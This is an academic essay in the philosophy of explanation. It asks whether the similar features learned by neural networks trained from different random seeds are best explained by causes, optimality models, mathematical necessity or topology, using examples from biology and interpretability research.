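Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models in biology explain without accurately representing causes. An optimality model identifies which of the available options does best under certain constraints. His example is G. A. Parker's study of why dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. Longer copulation fertilises more eggs, but each extra minute adds less and delays the search for another mate. Males spend an average of 156 minutes per cycle searching and guarding, so copulating for c minutes gives a rate of

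eggs fertilised in c minutes / (156 + c)

Using the measured fertilisation curve, Parker calculated that the rate is highest when c is 41 minutes, fairly close to the observed average. The model leaves out earlier generations of flies and assumes an infinite population so that chance plays no part in evolution. Rice argues that a model with more of the actual causes could explain less well, because the trade-off is what matters.

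He also sets a condition that applies directly to neural networks. A model that shows an option is the best available also needs accurate assumptions about why the system should be expected to reach it. Dravid and colleagues explain selective neurons with an optimality model, in which a network divides a limited budget among features of unequal importance. The model predicts which features get neurons of their own if training finds the best allocation, but it gives no reason to think that training does. Ziyin and Chuang's proof about SGD noise has the same gap.

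Whether Rice's examples are non-causal depends on what counts as causal information. In *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, Skow includes much more than the naming of a cause. Suppose only Huey, Dewey and Louie could have broken a window. Learning that Dewey didn't throw anything partly explains the breakage, because it rules out one possible history. Skow also includes information about what would have led to a different outcome. Suppose the knob on a stove is turned halfway and the water is at 80 degrees. We understand the temperature better if we also know what it would be at every other setting.

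On this theory, the formula for the two weights is causal information. The strength of weight decay, λ, works like the knob. The weights end at √(s − λ), so with s = 1, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.36 lowers them from 0.995 to 0.8. Dellsén (2016), in *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)*, replies that Skow's theory is too permissive. Almost any informative fact about a system rules out some possible history. A proof that no network of a given size can solve a task, for example, would rule out every history in which one did, but it seems odd to call the proof causal for that reason. Skow says, however, that the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't causally explain the flagpole's height, because it doesn't narrow down the possible causes.

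In *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, Skow separates the reasons why something happened from the reasons why those are reasons. Suppose Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. The catch mattered only because Jill had thrown the rock, but her throw is not a reason why the window is intact.

Skow applies this to the sex ratio. He thinks Sober looked for too specific a cause, such as the exact ratio in the year 1000, and that the cause of today's ratio is that the population was never all male or all female. Fisher's argument shows why that was enough. It is a good response to the question because nobody would believe the answer without it, but Skow thinks it isn't part of the answer.

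Skow's theory works well for a single run. The two weights ended up equal because they didn't start as exact opposites and training applied weight decay for long enough, and the equation for a² − b² explains why those causes were sufficient. But people who ask why runs in general agree want to know why the other differences between their starting weights didn't matter, and the equation shows this directly. So a fact that Skow would treat as background when explaining one run is the main part of the explanation for the agreement. This limits how much his theory can settle here, but doesn't refute it, because the theory is about particular events.

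Potochnik argues that such explanations can be causal without following a process, because they describe causal patterns, which include both what an outcome depends on and the range of circumstances in which it does so. Changing the office temperature would change the coffee's final temperature, but changing the coffee's starting temperature would not. Both facts are useful, and a detailed record of one cup's cooling might reveal neither. Pendergraft also requires explanations to be causal but denies that more causal information always improves them.

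Potochnik's account also fits the dung flies. If females became harder to find, males would have to search longer for each one, and the best copulation time would increase. The model therefore identifies search time as something that would change the outcome, though Rice is right that it doesn't describe how the flies evolved.

Most of the evidence about training runs seems best understood as identifying causes of agreement without following any run from step to step, because researchers can make the relevant changes. True labels make later layers agree where random labels don't, and weight decay makes attention heads more stable. Grimsley argues in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that causal explanations of deep networks fail because the networks are too complex for anyone to work out the causal relations between their parts. That may be true of a network's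 inner workings, but explaining agreement between runs doesn't always require knowing those relations, since researchers can change the labels and measure the effect on agreement.

### When training has many possible endpoints

All these explanations face a problem if different starts lead to different results. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that they often should, because deep networks can fit data in many ways and training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the patchwork with a single general method, though networks may still do so, typically only when something strongly favours simpler solutions. If Freeborn is right, good performance is little reason to expect that two runs learned the same patchwork.

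Differences between researchers' descriptions of two runs are weaker evidence that training has multiple endpoints. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour, by analogy with identifiability in statistics. If the standards don't guarantee this, the descriptions can differ even when both runs reached the same solution, just as repeated circuit searches on one model can give different circuits.

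If training can end at many different solutions, an explanation that ignores the path can cover only what those solutions have in common. To test whether it can cover a given property, researchers can list the solutions that training reaches from a stated range of starting points and check whether the property is the same in all of them. The property may be much more general than a neuron or a direction, and the result can differ between two properties of the same network.

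| System | Can be explained without the path | Still depends on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks with weight decay | The similarity between inputs in the hidden layer | Which neurons carry it |
| Clock networks | Probably the use of frequencies | Which frequencies a small network keeps |
| Classifiers and language models with nearly equal log-probabilities | The final representation, up to a linear map | The linear map |
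| SAEs trained on artificial data with 20 features in a plane | Probably the plane | The directions of latents within it |
| GPT-2 | Possibly the presence of some neurons with simple roles | Most individual neurons |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. For the linear networks there is a proof, at least in the simplest cases. For the plane, the evidence is an experiment in which SAEs recovered it better than chance, though not perfectly. For GPT-2, nobody has shown which roles the task requires, so "possibly" means only that the recurring neurons are consistent with that explanation.

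A property can also be too general to be worth explaining. Weak universality has this problem when the family of features is too broad. The property "uses frequencies" is specific enough, because a network that memorised the table would not have it. For language models, researchers would first have to define the family without relying on the features they happened to find, and then show that training rarely produces features outside it.

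An explanation also has to account for partial agreement. Two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, which contradicts both the argument that all runs must have the same features and the argument that they should have none in common. A good explanation would predict roughly how much they share.

We can sometimes explain the agreement between clock networks without knowing any run's history. Suppose every run trains on the whole addition table and keeps exactly five of the 56 frequencies. All the frequencies are equivalent in this task, so each has a 5/56 chance of being kept in any one run and a (5/56)² chance of being kept in both of two independent runs. Summing over the 56 frequencies gives an average overlap of 25/56, or about 0.45 shared frequencies per pair of runs. This holds even if some sets of five are more likely than others. The starting weights still explain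 why a particular pair shares frequency 14, but the average doesn't depend on the details of any pair. No comparable calculation exists for the 42% of SAE latents or the few per cent of GPT-2's neurons that recur.

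## Can mathematics explain the agreement without causes?

Two clock networks that each keep five of the 56 frequencies may share none. If each kept 30, they would have to share at least four, because 30 + 30 is four more than 56. No starting weights or optimiser could change that. Some philosophers think that facts like this explain events without giving information about their causes. If they are right, a theorem that two networks must match might explain why they match.

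### Strawberries that nobody can share equally

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) gives the example of a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by three. This explains both why she failed on one occasion and why she fails every time.

In another of his examples, nobody in Königsberg in 1735 could take a walk that crossed each of the town's bridges exactly once. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another. Every piece of land therefore needs an even number of bridges, unless the walk starts or ends there. Königsberg had four pieces of land, each with an odd number of bridges.

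Many ordinary explanations also use mathematics. A physicist solves an integral to explain the strength of the electric field near a charged wire, but the explanation still depends on a law about what charges do. Lange calls an explanation distinctively mathematical if it shows that the outcome was more necessary than any causal law could make it. If walkers had failed to cross all the bridges of Königsberg because someone was waiting to shoot them, the explanation would be causal, and they could have succeeded in other circumstances, whereas no change in circumstances could make 23 divisible by three.

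These explanations can also include ordinary facts. The mother might have had 24 strawberries, but when we ask why she couldn't share 23 equally among three children, we take both numbers as given, as part of the task. Similarly, arithmetic explains why two networks that each keep 30 frequencies must share at least four, but not why they kept 30.

The average overlap of 25/56 between networks with five frequencies is a less clear case. Lange discusses a similar example from Lipton, in which sticks thrown spinning into the air are more often nearly horizontal than nearly vertical because a stick can be horizontal in many directions but vertical in only two. Lange suspects that this explanation also assumes that the throw is equally likely to give a stick any orientation. If all the sticks were spinning steadily about horizontal axes, they would be vertical as often as horizontal. The average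 overlap likewise depends on how the computer draws the starting weights. If both runs used the same seed, they would share all five frequencies. The calculation is therefore more like an explanation of how often a fair coin lands heads.

### What an alignment theorem makes necessary

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on matching neurons is a better candidate. If a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees at least 80 matches between any two solutions that agree exactly up to a linear map at that layer and the next.

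If someone asks why two networks that meet all these conditions match in at least 80 neurons, this explains the match in Lange's way, as well as the answer about the strawberries does. But people who ask why different seeds lead to similar features usually assume only that the runs have the same data, architecture and training procedure. They also want to know why both runs solved the task and why their layers agree up to a linear map.

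The theorem doesn't depend on training, so it would also apply to two networks whose weights an engineer had set by hand. Given the theorem, solutions of this kind must align, but the explanation of why training reached such solutions is still causal.

Mathematics explains failure more completely than success. A mother with 24 strawberries could give each of her three children eight, but she would still have to hand them out. Similarly, a theorem can show that no two solutions differ in more than 20 neurons, but it can't ensure that training finds a solution.

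Real networks also meet the conditions only approximately. The version of the theorem that allows for errors contains a constant that nobody has calculated for a standard architecture, so we don't know how much agreement, if any, the theorem guarantees between a particular pair of trained networks.

Yamins and Nayebi call the shared constraints on artificial networks and brains "a causal explanation" of their similar representations, but they also call the convergence "probably mathematically inevitable". These descriptions are compatible if they apply to different parts of what happened. Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* that describing the fact to be explained more precisely can reveal causal and non-causal explanations that complement each other. Here, causes would explain how training produced two solutions to a hard task, and mathematics would explain why two such solutions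 can't differ much.

### Constraints and accidents

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) defend explanations based on constraints. Critics had argued that artificial networks can't help us understand the brain because the networks are too complicated to understand. Cao and Yamins reply that we can understand a complicated system by learning what it had to do and what resources it had, even if we can't follow its mechanism.

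For example, many neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to edges at particular orientations. Olshausen and Field trained a network to transmit images accurately with as little activity as possible, and it developed similar edge detectors. The competing demands for accuracy and low activity help explain why edge detectors appear, even without a formula for the final weights.

How much the constraints explain depends on the range of possible solutions. If all good solutions resemble one another, any system that performs the task well must have certain features. If many very different solutions exist, the one we observe is largely an accident of history. Cao and Yamins also describe an intermediate case, in which many solutions were possible but related species share one because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

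Researchers can test for inheritance more easily in networks than in animals. Two SAEs that start from the same random weights are like related species, because their agreement may come from their common starting point. Retraining them from independent seeds rules this out.

Cao and Yamins also argue for contravariance, the principle that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. The two most different solutions to the harder task therefore can't be further apart than those to the easier one. But a typical pair of solutions to the harder task can be further apart than a typical pair for the easier one. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a line, and only those at 0 and 10 also solve a harder task. The average distance between two different solutions rises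 from 4.4 to 10. Experiments therefore have to test whether independent runs agree more on harder tasks.

Cao and Yamins think we understand a system when we know how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it, and they count evolutionary goals among those factors. So they don't offer constraints as an alternative to causes.

### Explanations from topology

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, makes a stronger case for explanations without causes. Topological properties include how the parts of a network connect, and features of a shape that survive stretching, such as the number of holes. Rabiza uses a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a has the property F topologically explains why b has the property G if and only if:

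1. a has F, which is a topological property.
2. b has G, which is an empirical property.
3. If a had had a different topological property instead of F, b would have had a different empirical property instead of G.
4. The fact that a has F answers the question of why b has G.

Here a and b may be the same thing. Rabiza's simplest example, which comes from a 2014 essay by Olah, is a network that sorts numbers into two classes. Class A contains the numbers from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B contains those from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, whose output either rises or falls steadily as the input increases. Any cut-off on that output separates low inputs from high ones. Class A lies between the two parts of class B, so no cut-off can separate the classes, whatever the seed or the amount of training.

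With two hidden units, one can switch on at −1/2 and the other at 1/2, so that class A consists of the inputs for which only the first is on. The argument proves that one unit must fail and that two can succeed. Rabiza's conclusion that a network with two or more hidden units would classify the data accurately is slightly too strong, because training still has to find suitable weights.

Two of Rabiza's other examples come from real image classifiers. Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) treated each first-layer filter as a point in space and used persistent homology, which finds loops and other holes in a cloud of points and measures the range of scales over which they last. Across several architectures and datasets, the filters formed a single loop of edge detectors at different orientations. Networks with a clearer loop tended to perform better on new data.

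They also tested the connection by training networks on handwritten digits with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop of filters, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the other two kinds on a different set of digit images. Rabiza considers this some of the clearest evidence in the field, but points out that nobody tested the effect of removing a loop that a network has already learned.

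Two runs can share the loop even if none of their filters match exactly. One run could have a filter for edges at 10 degrees and the other at 15, and both filters would lie on the loop. Geometry explains why edge detectors for every orientation form a loop, since an edge that turns all the way round returns to where it started. But it doesn't explain why the filters detect edges in the first place, which depends on the images and the training.

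Purvine and colleagues (2023) compared layers of image classifiers across 100 training runs, using distances based on persistent homology. The distances hardly changed with the random starting weights, but did change with the depth of the layer, the architecture and alterations to the input. This is further evidence that networks trained from different seeds agree, but it doesn't explain why. The comparison is also lenient, because persistent homology ignores which input each point represents. If the points for cats formed a loop in one network and the points for trucks formed the same loop in another, the method would treat them as identical.

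Rabiza concedes that many published cases show only a correlation between a topological property and a network's performance. He calls these candidate explanations because they don't establish the third condition. Experiments can't always settle the matter, since changing a topological property usually changes several related properties.

### Does agreement between seeds fit the schema?

The number classifier also shows how a task could force two runs to agree. Suppose each hidden unit is either on or off, with one switching point. The classification has to change once between −2/3 and −1/3 and again between 1/3 and 2/3, so a successful network with two units must have one switching point in each gap. Any two successful runs therefore have corresponding units, although the exact switching points may differ. With three units, the third could switch elsewhere without affecting the answer, so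 only two are certain to have a counterpart.

This example meets the first condition because it has a clear topological property, with one class lying between two separate parts of the other. In a large network, the nearest equivalent might be that the task needs most of a layer's neurons. That isn't obviously topological, though Rabiza allows the schema to cover other abstract properties. A bigger problem is that nobody has shown this property in a layer of a language model.

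The second condition requires a specific empirical result. "The runs agree" is too vague, because two runs can agree up to a linear map while most of their neurons differ. In GPT-2, only a few per cent of neurons match across runs, so an explanation of why neurons match would have to apply only to those.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Adding a third unit to the number classifier weakens the guarantee, but runs may still agree completely if training always puts the spare unit in the same place. We can't use a theorem that guarantees a minimum level of agreement to predict how much agreement there would be if that minimum were lower. In Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers, wider networks were more similar to each other, even though extra width weakens the guarantee for a given task.

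To establish the third condition, researchers therefore need experiments that change the width, the labels or the training procedure before training and measure the agreement afterwards. This order makes the explanation look causal by Rabiza's own standard. He calls topological explanations non-causal partly because topological properties don't precede what they explain.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the question. A property that both runs share could explain why they agree rather than differ, but not why neuron 17 detects curves in one run and fur in the other.

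### Is a trained network a mathematical object?

The distinction between causal and mathematical explanation is less clear if networks are themselves mathematical. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that a learned model is an abstract object, like other software. Running the model on a chip is a causal process, but the same model can run on many chips, and a hardware fault doesn't change what the model's output should be. On this view, a model has no causes inside it. Its outputs still depend on its inputs, and the function it learns depends on the data, the optimiser and the starting weights, so researchers can ask what would happen if these were different.

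In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also regard networks as mathematical objects. But they think interpretability researchers should look for causal explanations, because these researchers study networks as scientists study nature, through observation and experiment. Researchers can even change any part of a network and repeat the experiment exactly.

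Buijsman's view creates a problem for explaining the agreement by mathematical necessity alone. Once the seed, data and settings are fixed, an ordinary training run is a calculation, and its result is as necessary as the result of dividing 23 by three. A complete record of every step would prove that this run had to learn frequency 14. But records of individual runs don't explain why runs in general agree. That explanation requires a result that covers many seeds at once.

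Grimsley doubts that existing accounts of non-causal explanation fit deep networks, though he finds them more promising than causal ones. In the Königsberg example, it is clear how the mathematical diagram represents the town. An explanation of how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas must also involve the actual difference between the fruits, and it isn't clear how the network's mathematics relates to that difference. He also considers the idea that models explain what they represent, but objects that the trained model is itself one of the things we want to explain.

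His worry about the connection with the world is less serious for a theorem about two networks, because the networks are its subject. But the worry still applies to what the matching neurons detect. The alignment theorem would hold whether every matched pair responded to curves or to some pattern that people have no name for. To explain why two image classifiers both have curve detectors, researchers also need facts about photographs.

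### Which fact explains which?

Mathematical arguments often work in both directions, but explanations usually don't. In *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, Craver and Povich (2017) object that we can reverse Lange's examples. Suppose Mary has shared her strawberries equally among three children. She can't have had 23, because 23 isn't divisible by three. But the equal shares don't explain why she didn't have 23. Craver and Povich think the original explanation works in only one direction because the pile of strawberries is the source of the children's portions. If so, the explanation depends partly on facts about the world that the mathematics leaves out.

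The alignment theorem has the same problem. Suppose two solutions agree up to a linear map at both layers, but only 50 of the 500 neurons in the first layer match. Then some network of that design could solve the task using at most 50 neurons in that layer. The inference is useful, but the mismatch between two runs doesn't explain why the task needs so few neurons.

Some philosophers have tried to find the direction of explanation by asking what would happen if things were different. If there are 23 strawberries and three children, equal sharing will fail, but the failure doesn't determine how many strawberries there were. Lange replies, as Buijsman describes it, that this difference disappears once we add enough detail. If each of three children got seven strawberries and two were left over, there must have been 23.

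Lange also replies directly to Craver and Povich in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), arguing that the ordinary facts in a genuine explanation are part of the task or arrangement in question, unlike those in the reversed version. This works fairly well for the reversed theorem, since the difficulty of the task is part of what the networks face, while the number of matching neurons is not. But the theorem also assumes that the networks agree up to a linear map, which is a result of training and not part of the task.

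Buijsman suggests that explanations of software get their direction from the order in which a computer carries out its steps. The data and starting weights come first, then training, then the finished network, so on his account the data can explain the features but not the reverse. He accepts that this account doesn't cover general constraints, such as the theorem that three common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once except in special cases, because these constraints aren't steps in any procedure.

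The order of steps doesn't show which fact explains the other in the alignment theorem either. If all the neurons in two layers match up to scale, the layers also agree up to a linear map, and under the theorem's other conditions the converse holds. Both facts describe the same finished layers, so neither comes first. The theorem shows that they go together, but to explain why both are true of two training runs, we have to look at what came before, including the task, the architecture and the way training used them.
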